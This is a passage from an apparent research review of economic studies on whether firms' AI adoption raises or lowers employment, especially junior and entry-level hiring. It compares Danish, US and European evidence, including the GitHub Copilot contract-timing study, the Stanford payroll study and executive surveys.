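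Adoption also explains little of the difference in employment between industries. Industries with more AI-exposed work lost employment relative to others, but only about a quarter of that relative loss came from adopters falling behind their industry peers. The rest came from more firms of every kind shrinking in those industries.

### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used the same wage register and found no such fall. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, accounting and customer support. About 43 percent of employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots. The researchers compared these workplaces with the rest, before and after ChatGPT's release, up to December 2024.

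Employment, hiring and departures changed by similar amounts in both groups, including among early-career workers. The estimates rule out effects on recorded hours or earnings of more than 2 percent. The results were no different at workplaces that also bought their own chatbot and trained people to use it. Some other researchers, including Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, infer adoption from job ads for workers with AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such ads reveal much about the use of ordinary chatbots.

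Selection may be a smaller problem in Humlum and Vestergaard's study than in most studies of adoption. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that larger Danish firms and those with better digital infrastructure are more likely to adopt AI. Whether a firm encourages chatbot use is much harder to predict, since its observable characteristics explain only 1.3 percent of the variation within an occupation. So Humlum and Vestergaard were often comparing similar firms, though these could still differ in ways the records don't capture.

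The two Danish studies cover nearly the same two years but disagree. One reason may be that employer encouragement is an imprecise measure of chatbot use. Even where employers did nothing about chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used one at work, and some employers may have started encouraging their staff only shortly before the survey. Both problems would pull the estimate towards zero.

A statistical choice could have the same effect. The estimates that rule out changes above 2 percent allow adopters a separate time trend, fitted to the whole period, including the months after ChatGPT's release. As Humlum and Vestergaard note when discussing workers who changed occupation, such a trend absorbs part of what happened after the release. If adopters had fallen behind steadily, as in the central bank's paper, the estimates would have understated the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard's month-by-month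 estimates avoid this problem but are less precise, ruling out changes above 3 percent in workers' earnings.

The central bank's method has the opposite weakness, because it treats any departure from the 2021 and 2022 trend as something to explain. The true effect on Danish adopters by the end of 2024 was therefore probably a fall of less than 6 percent, and may have been zero.

### Using GitHub's contract dates to deal with selection

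In all these comparisons, companies chose for themselves whether and when to adopt AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, by Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research, uses a feature of GitHub's contracts that changed when companies adopted AI but had nothing to do with their hiring plans. GitHub is a platform owned by Microsoft where companies store and review their software code.

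GitHub launched Copilot, its AI coding assistant, for large customers in January 2023. Programmers at a big company can't install such a tool until lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers approve it. Those approvers already meet GitHub's sales staff at scheduled contract reviews, so a company with a review in February 2023 had an easy chance to buy Copilot months before one with a review in November. GitHub had fixed both dates before Copilot went on sale.

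Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 companies in the Americas and Europe, averaging 8,284 employees each, from January 2021 to June 2025. Their staffing data came from Revelio, and they thank Lisa Simon, who co-wrote the Ramp-Revelio report, for help with the data. They compared companies that had reached their first review after the launch with companies that had not.

A year after the review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot, and they were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical staff a month. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, then the whole fall must have come from the companies that bought Copilot because of the review. To estimate the effect on those companies, the researchers divided the change in hiring by the change in adoption. With quarterly figures, in log points, this gives:

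> Effect of adopting Copilot = −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34, or 29 percent less technical hiring

The fall was mostly in hiring of junior software engineers. Among companies that adopted because of the review, it dropped by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers did not detectably change. Outside hiring into junior software jobs was about 9 percent lower after a review, before scaling for adoption. The researchers found no increase in departures and no clear change in the total number of technical staff.

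The average company had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6 percent fall in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2 percent of the technical staff, which is too small a change to detect with these data.

### How convincing is the GitHub result?

Raymond and Dillon say they provide the first credible causal evidence on how adopting generative AI affects hiring. Their design deals with selection better than the other studies do. Before the launch, future Copilot buyers differed from other companies in size, hiring and the share of engineers on their staff. But companies with early and late reviews were similar in almost everything except size, and allowing for different trends by size barely changed the results.

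The estimates are much less certain than the design. The 95 percent range for the 29 percent figure runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. For junior engineers, it runs from a fall of 72 percent to a rise of 1 percent. Even before scaling, the quarterly fall in technical hiring is not statistically significant, and the monthly fall is significant only in the eleventh and twelfth months after the review. The finding on departures is also uncertain, since the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 12 percent.

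The evidence that companies shifted away from junior coders is stronger. After a review, junior hiring in the four most code-heavy roles fell by about 16 percent relative to junior hiring in other technical roles, a difference more than three times its standard error. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern. A general hiring freeze would not easily explain this, and the companies also kept hiring accountants at the usual rate.

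The researchers also considered whether hiring drops after any contract review, perhaps because companies set their budgets then. They tested this by pretending each review had happened a year earlier, before the launch, and found no significant effect. But this check covers only two quarters after the imaginary review, and hiring fell most in the third and fourth quarters after the real one. At two quarters, technical hiring was 3.3 log points lower in the check and 5.0 log points lower after the real reviews, a difference too small to mean much. The check is more reassuring for junior engineers, because its estimate for them is close to zero.

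The comparison group may also be a problem for longer-term estimates. Reviews came about once a year, so a year after one company's review in 2023, nearly all the others had been reviewed too. The only companies left for comparison were those whose first review came in 2024 or later, presumably because they had longer contracts. The test of whether early and late companies were alike splits them at June 2023, so it can't show whether this small group resembled the rest.

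The evidence that Copilot led large companies to hire fewer junior programmers is fairly convincing, but how many fewer is much less clear. Technical hiring at these companies fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot accounted for between 10 and 51 percent of that decline, depending on how far their result applies to other adopters.

### Listed companies that talk about AI

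Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a language model to classify transcripts of listed companies' earnings calls. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described using or investing in AI on calls in two consecutive quarters. They paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that never qualified and had similar size, finances and past growth. After ChatGPT's release, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at the adopters than at the companies they were paired with.

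They interpret this as a sign that AI has begun to replace labor since ChatGPT's release. But adopters' employment was already growing about 0.3 points a year more slowly before the release, and the difference between the two periods is smaller than its margin of error. The change in revenue growth is clearer. Adopters' revenue growth lagged by about 1.8 points a year before the release and roughly kept pace afterwards.

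Averaged over the whole period, employment growth slowed most at mid-sized companies, by about 1.9 points a year. At US technology companies, it slowed by about 1.4 points a year. The growth that Kharazian and colleagues found at small firms in the Information sector therefore doesn't seem to extend to listed technology companies that talk about AI.

How much a company talks about AI is a poor measure of how much it uses AI, and the error may not be random. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that a company may start discussing AI at the same time as it plans a restructuring. An executive who is about to slow hiring has a good reason to tell investors about AI, whether or not the software does any of the work.

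### Studies that found growth

The closest match to the Ramp-Revelio result is a European Central Bank blog post by Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, which used a 2025 survey of about 5,300 euro-area firms. Firms that used AI at all were no more likely than others to be adding staff, but heavy users were about 4 percent more likely. Small firms accounted for this difference.

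Firms that used AI for research and innovation tended to add staff, while those that used it to cut labor costs hired less and laid off more. Only 15 percent of firms using AI gave cutting labor costs as a reason.

This is a snapshot, so it can't show whether heavy AI use or expansion came first. Lebastard and Sondermann adjusted for changes in each firm's sales, profits and investment, which should remove some of the bias from growing firms buying more of everything. But if AI raises sales and those sales lead to hiring, the adjustment also removes part of the effect they wanted to measure.

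*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper on European firms, found that firms that adopted AI were more productive and that their employment did not fall in the short run.

Economists had also linked AI to growth before ChatGPT. As Kharazian and colleagues recount, Babina and co-authors (2024) measured AI investment by the share of a company's workforce with AI skills on their résumés, and found that sales and employment grew faster at companies that invested more. But this was mostly an earlier kind of AI, which companies hired specialists to build, whereas a company can subscribe to a chatbot without hiring anyone.

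### Why did small US adopters grow while small Danish adopters fell behind?

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, as this table shows.

| Study | Adopters | Compared with | Data cover | Result for adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms with high AI spending per employee | Firms that became heavy adopters later | January 2021 to February 2026 | 10.2% more staff, averaged over two years |
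| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | Firms using no AI, each measured against its own trend | 2021 to late 2025 | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots | Workplaces that don't | Up to December 2024 | No change above 2% |
| Raymond and Dillon | Large companies that bought GitHub Copilot | Companies with later contract reviews | January 2021 to June 2025 | 29% less technical hiring, no clear change in technical headcount |
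| Rice and Guerrini | Listed companies that describe using AI | Similar companies that don't | 2010 to 2025 | Growth 0.7 points a year slower after ChatGPT |
| Lebastard and Sondermann | Euro-area firms that use AI heavily | Other firms in the survey | 2025 | 4% more likely to be adding staff |

Differences in timing don't explain the contrast between the United States and Denmark, because the US estimate at 24 months covers roughly the same years as the Danish one. That US estimate puts heavy adopters 57 percent ahead of their comparison group, while the Danish adopters were 6 percent behind theirs.

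The use of online profiles instead of payroll records probably isn't the main reason either. Raymond and Dillon compared Revelio's counts with the staff numbers in companies' annual reports, for the 19 percent of their sample that file them. The correlation was 0.76 for workforce size but only 0.58 for annual growth. But random errors would make the US estimate less precise without pushing it upwards, and Raymond and Dillon found less hiring using Revelio's data.

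They also found that headcount and hiring can move in opposite directions. When they simply compared Copilot adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at adopters fell by about 10 percent relative to non-adopters, while technical headcount rose by about 7 percent. The adopters had hired heavily in 2021, so their workforce was larger even as their hiring slowed. This can explain some disagreements between studies, but it doesn't explain the Danish result, because Bonin and colleagues found that both hiring and headcount fell. It also doesn't explain the growth at heavy US adopters, because Kharazian and colleagues measured headcount from the month before adoption, after any earlier surge in hiring.

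The choice of baseline matters more, because it can reverse the result. Suppose adopters grew by 10 log points a year before they bought AI and by 7 a year afterwards, while other firms grew by 3 a year throughout. After two years, the adopters have outgrown the others by 8 log points, so a comparison of growth since adoption makes AI look good for jobs. But the adopters are also 6 log points below their own earlier trend, while the other firms are still on theirs, so the Danish method makes AI look bad for jobs.

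This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Heavy US adopters had been growing only slightly faster than the firms that became heavy adopters later, so measuring both groups against their own trends would shrink the gap but not reverse it. Comparing heavy adopters with firms that never adopted, as the Danish study did, wouldn't reverse it either, because that comparison gave a gap of 12.6 percent in the US data.

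The firms also differed in how much AI they used. The Danish survey counts a firm as an adopter if it uses AI at all, so many of its adopters may be closer to the light adopters in the US data, whose staff numbers did not detectably change. The euro-area survey also found more hiring only among heavy users. Light use could explain why Danish adopters didn't grow faster than other firms, but not why small ones fell 15 percent below trend, far outside the range for light adopters in the United States.

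The kind of firm may matter most. The average company in the Danish sample was 22 years old and had about 60 employees. Heavy US adopters were much smaller on average, and many were probably newly funded startups that could use AI to build more. An established accounting firm with a steady list of clients may need fewer recruits to do the same work. AI could therefore increase hiring at startups and reduce it at established firms, or the startups may have grown because of their funding rather than AI.

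One Danish result fits either explanation. Among firms with fewer than 100 staff, the fastest-growing adopters grew about as fast relative to trend as the fastest-growing non-adopters. Adopters lagged non-adopters among firms with middling or weaker growth. Heavy US adopters are probably more like the fast-growing Danish firms than the typical Danish firm, and adoption at the fast-growing Danish firms was not associated with more or fewer jobs.

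## Do entry-level workers gain or lose?

Small companies that bought a lot of AI increased their entry-level staff faster than their other staff. Junior workers fared worse at larger adopters and in the occupations most exposed to AI. Large employers have far more entry-level jobs, so the losses probably outnumber the gains, but economists still disagree about how much AI caused either.

### Entry-level staff at heavy and light adopters

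Kharazian and colleagues estimated a 12.0 percent gap in entry-level headcount at heavy adopters. They also estimated that the mix of staff shifted in opposite directions at heavy and light adopters.

| Estimated effect | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level headcount | −1.7% | +12.0% |
| Headcount above entry level | +0.4% | +7.7% |
| Entry-level share of staff | −0.52 points | +1.15 points |
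| Share of managers and above | +0.66 points | −1.52 points |

Neither headcount estimate for light adopters differs significantly from zero. The changes in entry-level share are barely significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval for heavy adopters runs from just above zero to 2.3 percentage points. The difference between the two groups is more clearly significant, at about 2.6 times its standard error. The average heavy adopter had only about 10 entry-level workers, so a 12 percent gain is roughly one person.

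"Entry-level" here means the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority grades, not an age group. Revelio scores each position on the job itself, the person's work history and their age, then averages the three scores, so a 45-year-old receptionist could count as entry-level. Entry-level staff also far outnumber workers aged 22 to 25, who made up only 7.4 percent of employment in the Stanford payroll sample, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Heavy adopters could therefore have added entry-level staff without increasing their hiring of recent graduates.

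### Do these companies want recruits who know AI?

In Ramp's announcement, Kharazian writes that he believes heavy adopters are selecting people who use AI well, and that students and recent graduates are a natural place to look for them. He cites conversations with hiring managers in support.

The paper doesn't measure workers' AI skills, so it can't directly test whether companies hire entry-level workers for those skills, and it offers little indirect evidence that they do. Junior engineers' share of staff did not change, though they seem the most obvious recruits for a company that wants people who are good with AI. The share of staff with bachelor's degrees did not detectably rise either, as it might have if companies were seeking out new graduates.

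Growth alone could explain the shift, because new hires are usually more junior than existing staff. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that juniors made up about 50 percent of new hires at companies that adopted AI, but only 41 percent of their staff. Suppose a company with 27 employees, 10 of them entry-level, hires three more people than it otherwise would have. If half of the extra hires are entry-level, the entry-level share of staff rises from 37 to 38 percent, about as much as Kharazian and colleagues found.

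### Companies that advertise for people to bring in AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger, economists at Harvard, used Revelio's data and the same two junior grades but found that junior employment fell at adopters. The May 2026 version of their paper covers 281,111 US firms from 2015 to March 2025. To find adopters, they searched nearly 200 million job ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out ads for "GenAI integrators", people who would build generative AI into a company's work. The adopters were the 10,433 firms that had posted at least one such ad. They made up 3.7 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the jobs.

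Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed similar paths from 2015 to 2022. Over the six quarters from the start of 2023, it fell about 9 percent at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment at adopters kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger got about the same result when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which rules out any cause that affects both groups equally.

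These comparisons count a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it posted its first integrator ad in 2025. Most of the 10,433 firms had not yet posted one when junior employment began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. That is possible, but any other shock to the same firms in early 2023 would look the same in the data.

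They therefore also lined firms up by the date of their first integrator ad, using the same estimator as the Ramp-Revelio report. Junior employment did not differ significantly in the eight quarters before the ad, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This is their most convincing result, although the date of an ad is only a rough guide to when a company started using AI.

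Junior employment fell because adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter. Departures of juniors also fell, by about one. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80 percent, but they divide by the average for all firms, which was five junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired roughly 15, so their junior hiring fell by closer to 25 percent. The smaller figure fits better with the study of GitHub Copilot, in which large companies hired fewer junior programmers without any detectable rise in departures.

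### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kharazian and colleagues | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of adoption | Three months of AI spending | A job ad for someone to bring in AI |
| Adopters | 1,664 heavy, 3,969 light | 10,433 |
| Average headcount | 27 heavy, 193 light | 546 |
| Compared with | Later adopters with similar spending per employee | Firms without such an ad |
| Data cover | January 2021 to February 2026 | 2015 to March 2025 |
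| Entry-level or junior headcount | 12.0% higher at heavy adopters, averaged over two years | 8% lower after two years |

Firm size is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than industry. Hosseini and Lichtinger's average adopter had 20 times as many staff as the average heavy adopter, and they excluded firms that had filled fewer than 20 positions since 2021, which would remove many small startups. The industry mix was too similar to account for the different results, with about 64 percent of heavy adopters and about 61 percent of Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters in information, finance or professional services.

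Light adopters are closer to Hosseini and Lichtinger's firms in both size and results. A decline that starts after two quarters and reaches 8 percent after eight quarters would average about 3 percent over the two years. The estimate for light adopters is 1.7 percent fewer entry-level staff, with a range from 5 percent fewer to 2 percent more, which includes a 3 percent decline. The studies conflict more when they use similar comparison groups. Light adopters had 4.4 percent more entry-level staff than never-adopters, though that comparison is unreliable.

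The two signs of adoption may also reflect different plans. A company that hires a specialist to build AI into its work may be trying to automate that work, while a company that buys subscriptions may only be giving its staff a new tool.

### Why juniors could lose even if AI helps them most

In experiments, AI tends to help the least experienced workers most. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average, with the largest gains for novices. Such gains might lead companies to want more beginners.

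Hosseini and Lichtinger use a model with three effects to explain why entry-level workers might not gain. AI takes over some junior tasks completely, makes juniors faster at the rest, and may let them do work that used to require a senior colleague. Suppose a law firm has ten juniors, three who check documents and seven who draft them. AI takes over the checking and makes drafting 25 percent faster, so the same drafting now takes 5.6 people. Unless juniors take on enough senior work to fill the other 4.4 jobs, the firm needs fewer juniors.

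They looked for these changes in 355,013 job ads from 1,000 firms. Tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior ads, relative to junior ads at other firms, but not in their senior ads. The junior decline is only marginally significant. They found no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior ads, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest shift.

The model holds the company's output fixed, so it leaves out the scale effect. That effect is likely to be larger at a startup with a new product than at a large company in a mature market, so AI could affect entry-level workers differently at the two.

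### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers compares occupations, not companies that do and don't adopt AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It includes only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and follows workers of different ages within each group.

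Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. In the other three, it grew by about 10 percent. The study's headline figure is how far the exposed occupations fell short of matching that growth:

> Shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19, or 19 percent

About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Employment in the exposed occupations declined because employers hired fewer young workers, not because more of them left. Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

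On the new measure, the shortfall rose from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The earlier figure of 16 percent, from data up to September 2025, is not directly comparable. It came from a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same company, to remove the effects of a company doing well or badly overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they changed the headline figure because the new measure requires no modeling choices.

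The within-company evidence has also weakened. The researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing job codes. Under the sample rules of the original August 2025 paper, the estimated fall for young workers in the most exposed group shrank from 11.7 log points to 5.3 and is no longer statistically significant. The fall in the second most exposed group persisted, at 12.8 log points. Under looser sample rules, both falls are significant, at 6.8 and 11.3 log points respectively. Exposed young workers therefore seem to have lost ground within companies, but by less than 19 percent.

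### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

Most people agree that young graduates face a difficult job market, but they disagree about the cause. SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI tools and so has a stake in the answer. They found that job ads in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. They also note that almost half of the employment decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release the business version of ChatGPT until that August, and companies across the country seem unlikely to have reorganized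 their work around a chatbot by June.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little AI exposure. When they adjust for this sensitivity, young workers' employment in the most exposed group still falls by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries. They acknowledge that it may not reflect how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

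In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for changes at each company. They concede that other factors caused at least part of the earlier decline.

A correction after employers hired too many people during the pandemic could explain part of the decline, but not all of it. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 took employment below its relative level in 2018 and 2019. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference, so a correction in the tech industry can't explain the whole decline.

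Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that using a narrow age band, 22 to 25, exaggerates the harm to beginners. Workers leave this group when they turn 26, and only new hiring replaces them. If a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age hired nobody and laid nobody off for a year, it would lose a quarter of its 22- to 25-year-olds, while older groups would stay the same size. A general hiring slowdown could therefore look like a problem specific to the young. This aging effect can't explain on its own why exposed occupations did worse than others, but it can explain why a larger hiring slowdown in those occupations would show up mainly among the young.

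Aging also weakens one of the Stanford group's main replies, that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Suppose an occupation recruits only at age 22, and its employers cut that recruitment by 20 percent in 2022 and keep it at the lower level. Each year, a smaller group replaces a full-sized one, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 5 percent of its original level, until it is 20 percent lower after four years. The gap would therefore keep widening until 2026 even if employers made no further cuts after 2022. Critics would still have to explain why hiring stayed low as rates came down, and a gap that kept growing well into 2027 would be hard to attribute to a single cut in 2022.

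The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people handed over more tasks, but did not fall significantly where people worked with AI more. The link between handing over tasks and falling employment was weaker for older workers. Neither interest rates nor a pandemic boom would obviously produce this pattern.

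The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated fall from 18 points to 9. If AI mainly replaces knowledge people learn in college, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If graduate jobs weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

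Remote work is another possible cause. Using Revelio's data, economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it could explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in occupations exposed to AI. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted the fall after they accounted for remote work. It is unclear which dataset gives the right answer.

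The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data. In a large Census Bureau survey, it fell by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two figures are close in professional services, information and finance, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, young workers in exposed occupations gained in the survey. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain some of the difference. Still, the 19 percent figure seems to describe office-based industries better than the whole economy.

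### How startups can add beginners while the total falls

Suppose a city has ten startups and two large companies. Each startup has 10 entry-level workers, like the average heavy adopter, and each large company has 220, about as many as the average adopter in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. Suppose also that AI raises entry-level employment by 12 percent at the startups and lowers it by 8 percent at the large companies.

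| | Companies | Entry-level jobs before | Change | Entry-level jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | 10 | 100 | +12% | 112 |
| Large companies | 2 | 440 | −8% | 405 |
| Total | 12 | 540 | −4% | 517 |

A study that gave each company equal weight would find that entry-level employment rose by about 9 percent on average, because ten of the twelve companies grew, even though the city has 23 fewer entry-level jobs.

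The new jobs may also suit different people. If the startups hire salespeople and the large companies stop hiring junior programmers, a computer science graduate is worse off than the totals suggest.

The Stanford study would mostly detect the losses because ADP's sample overrepresents larger firms and the main analysis leaves out companies founded after January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they caution that jobs may be moving to small new businesses that ADP doesn't cover well. They also cite research suggesting that startups built around AI have more senior staff, so those jobs may not go to beginners.

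In the Ramp-Revelio estimates, the total change in entry-level jobs is as uncertain as the total change in all jobs. The estimated gain at heavy adopters is 12.0 percent, or about 2,000 entry-level jobs. The estimate for light adopters is a loss of nearly 7,000, with a range from a loss of about 20,000 to a gain of about 7,000.

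## What do managers say AI has done to staffing?

Most managers say that AI has hardly changed the number of people they employ. Those at large companies expect it to reduce their staff slightly, while those at small companies expect almost no change. Managers who do describe an effect usually say they decided not to hire. Payment and employment records don't contain such decisions, so Kharazian and colleagues couldn't measure them.

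### What executives expect

Yotzov and colleagues asked US executives what AI had done at their companies. Most of the companies used it, but the executives saw little effect on employment so far. Over the next three years they expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25 percent and lower headcount by 1.2 percent, or about one job at a company of 100 people. If productivity means output per worker, these answers imply that AI would raise output by only about 1 percent:

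> Output after three years ÷ output without AI = 1.0225 × 0.988 = 1.010

Output would have to rise by 2.25 percent to keep everyone employed. These executives expect AI to increase output, but by less than half that much.

In March 2026, Barrero and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier survey, asked companies how AI would affect their hiring over the next 12 months. On average, companies expected AI to reduce hiring by 0.8 percent for workers with college degrees and 1.1 percent for workers without them. In professional and business services, where companies planned to spend $3,470 per employee on AI in 2026, the expected fall for workers without degrees was 1.8 percent. This is some evidence against a general link between high AI spending and more hiring, though it comes from comparing whole industries.

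The question was about hiring, but the researchers describe some of the answers as changes in demand for workers. That could mean a much larger change, because a year's recruits are usually a small part of a company's staff.

Barrero and colleagues think their surveys make AI look worse for jobs than it will be. Executives can't report on companies that don't exist yet, and they may not foresee the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes across the economy. The lack of data on new companies matters when comparing the surveys with the Ramp-Revelio report, where the growth was at very small companies.

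### Large companies expect cuts and small ones don't

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7 percent in 2026, and smaller companies expected it to increase theirs by 0.08 percent. Both groups said AI had made almost no difference to employment in 2025.

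The average gain expected at small companies, 0.08 percent, depends on very few answers. Executives chose from ranges such as an increase of 1 to 5 percent, which the researchers counted as 3 percent. If nobody expected a bigger change, the companies that chose this range outnumbered those that chose the matching decrease by only 2.7 percent of the group, or about 15 of the roughly 570 small companies surveyed. It is safer to conclude that small companies expected no change.

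The answers also imply that AI would raise sales by a little under 2 percent at both large and small companies. Large companies expected to handle the extra sales with fewer people, and small ones with about the same number. When the researchers weighted the answers to represent the whole economy, they found an expected loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 percent of employment, with a 95 percent range from 262,000 to 741,000. About three quarters of the expected losses were in finance and high-skill services.

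De Lima, Johnston and Malin report that companies around the world gave similar answers to S&P Global. Over the previous 12 months, the share of companies that had cut staff because of AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added staff. For the year ahead, the share expecting cuts was 2 points higher than the share expecting additions. More small and medium-sized companies expected AI to add staff than to cut it, but far more large companies expected cuts than additions.

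These balances count companies, not jobs, so a negative balance doesn't necessarily mean jobs were lost overall. The balance varied by country, from +9 points in Italy to −6 in Britain, with no obvious explanation.

| Source | What it measures | Smaller companies | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baslandze and colleagues | Expected effect of AI on employment in 2026 | +0.08% (under 500 staff) | −0.7% (500 or more) |
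| De Lima and colleagues | Share expecting AI to add staff, minus share expecting cuts | +3 points | −13 points |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Headcount gap after adoption | +10.2% (heavy adopters, 27 staff on average) | −0.6% (light adopters, 193 on average) |

The Ramp-Revelio results follow the same pattern by size, but the gain at heavy adopters is far larger than small companies expected in the finance chiefs' survey. Differences in AI spending don't seem to explain this. The median small company in that survey planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, or about $30 a month, close to the heavy adopters' average of $33.67. If spending at that level usually raised headcount by 10 percent, finance chiefs would probably have expected a gain of more than 0.08 percent.

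The surveyed companies and the heavy adopters also differ in other ways. "Small" in the survey includes companies with several hundred employees, while many of the heavy adopters were probably startups. The heavy adopters also bought AI earlier, when fewer of their competitors had it.

The wording of the question may matter more, because Baslandze and colleagues asked only about changes due to AI. If a startup raises money, buys AI and then expands, its finance chief may say that AI had no effect on employment, while the Ramp-Revelio estimate would include the growth. The survey answers therefore fit the view that much of the 10.2 percent gap comes from funding and other causes of expansion. They don't prove it, because a finance chief may not realize that AI helped win the customers who paid for the new staff.

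### More hiring and more cuts at the same kind of employer

Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports on a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees. Those whose employers had adopted AI were more likely than other employees to say that their employer was expanding (34 percent versus 28 percent), and also more likely to say that it was cutting staff (23 percent versus 16 percent). The two differences nearly cancel out, with reports of expansion exceeding reports of cuts by 11 points at employers with AI and 12 points at the others.

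The balance between cuts and expansion was different at employers with 10,000 or more staff. Where the employer had adopted AI, 33 percent of employees reported cuts and 30 percent expansion. Where it had not, 23 percent reported cuts and 36 percent expansion.

This doesn't show that AI caused the cuts at the largest employers. Technology companies and banks are more likely than hospitals or supermarkets to use AI, and they may have been cutting staff for other reasons. Employees may also not know whether their employer has adopted AI. But the results suggest that companies growing or shrinking for other reasons are more likely to adopt AI. The average change in staffing across all adopters can then be close to zero even if few of them have kept staffing steady.

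### Hires that companies didn't make

Managers' examples show how AI can reduce employment without anyone losing a job. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* (2026) reports on a May survey of businesses in Arkansas, most of Missouri and parts of five other states. Forty-nine percent expected AI to have no noticeable effect on staffing within a year. Nearly 20 percent expected slight reductions, and 18 percent expected to need different skills but the same number of people.

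One accounting firm said AI had let it handle 30 to 40 percent more work, so it needed a smaller expansion than it had planned. A professional services firm said AI had helped its revenue grow by 35 percent in a year without extra staff. Only one of the published examples involved a lost job, at a restaurant where AI took over drive-through orders.

Interviews at companies that use Claude found similar results. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers held 66 interviews at 58 US businesses, including law firms, manufacturers, trucking companies and startups. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described eliminating someone's job. Most of the reductions in hiring were at companies that expected to grow without adding staff they would otherwise have needed. About a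 third came from not replacing people who resigned.

One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after it set up an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. The small Danish adopters that fell behind their earlier trend also did so by hiring less, not by losing more people.

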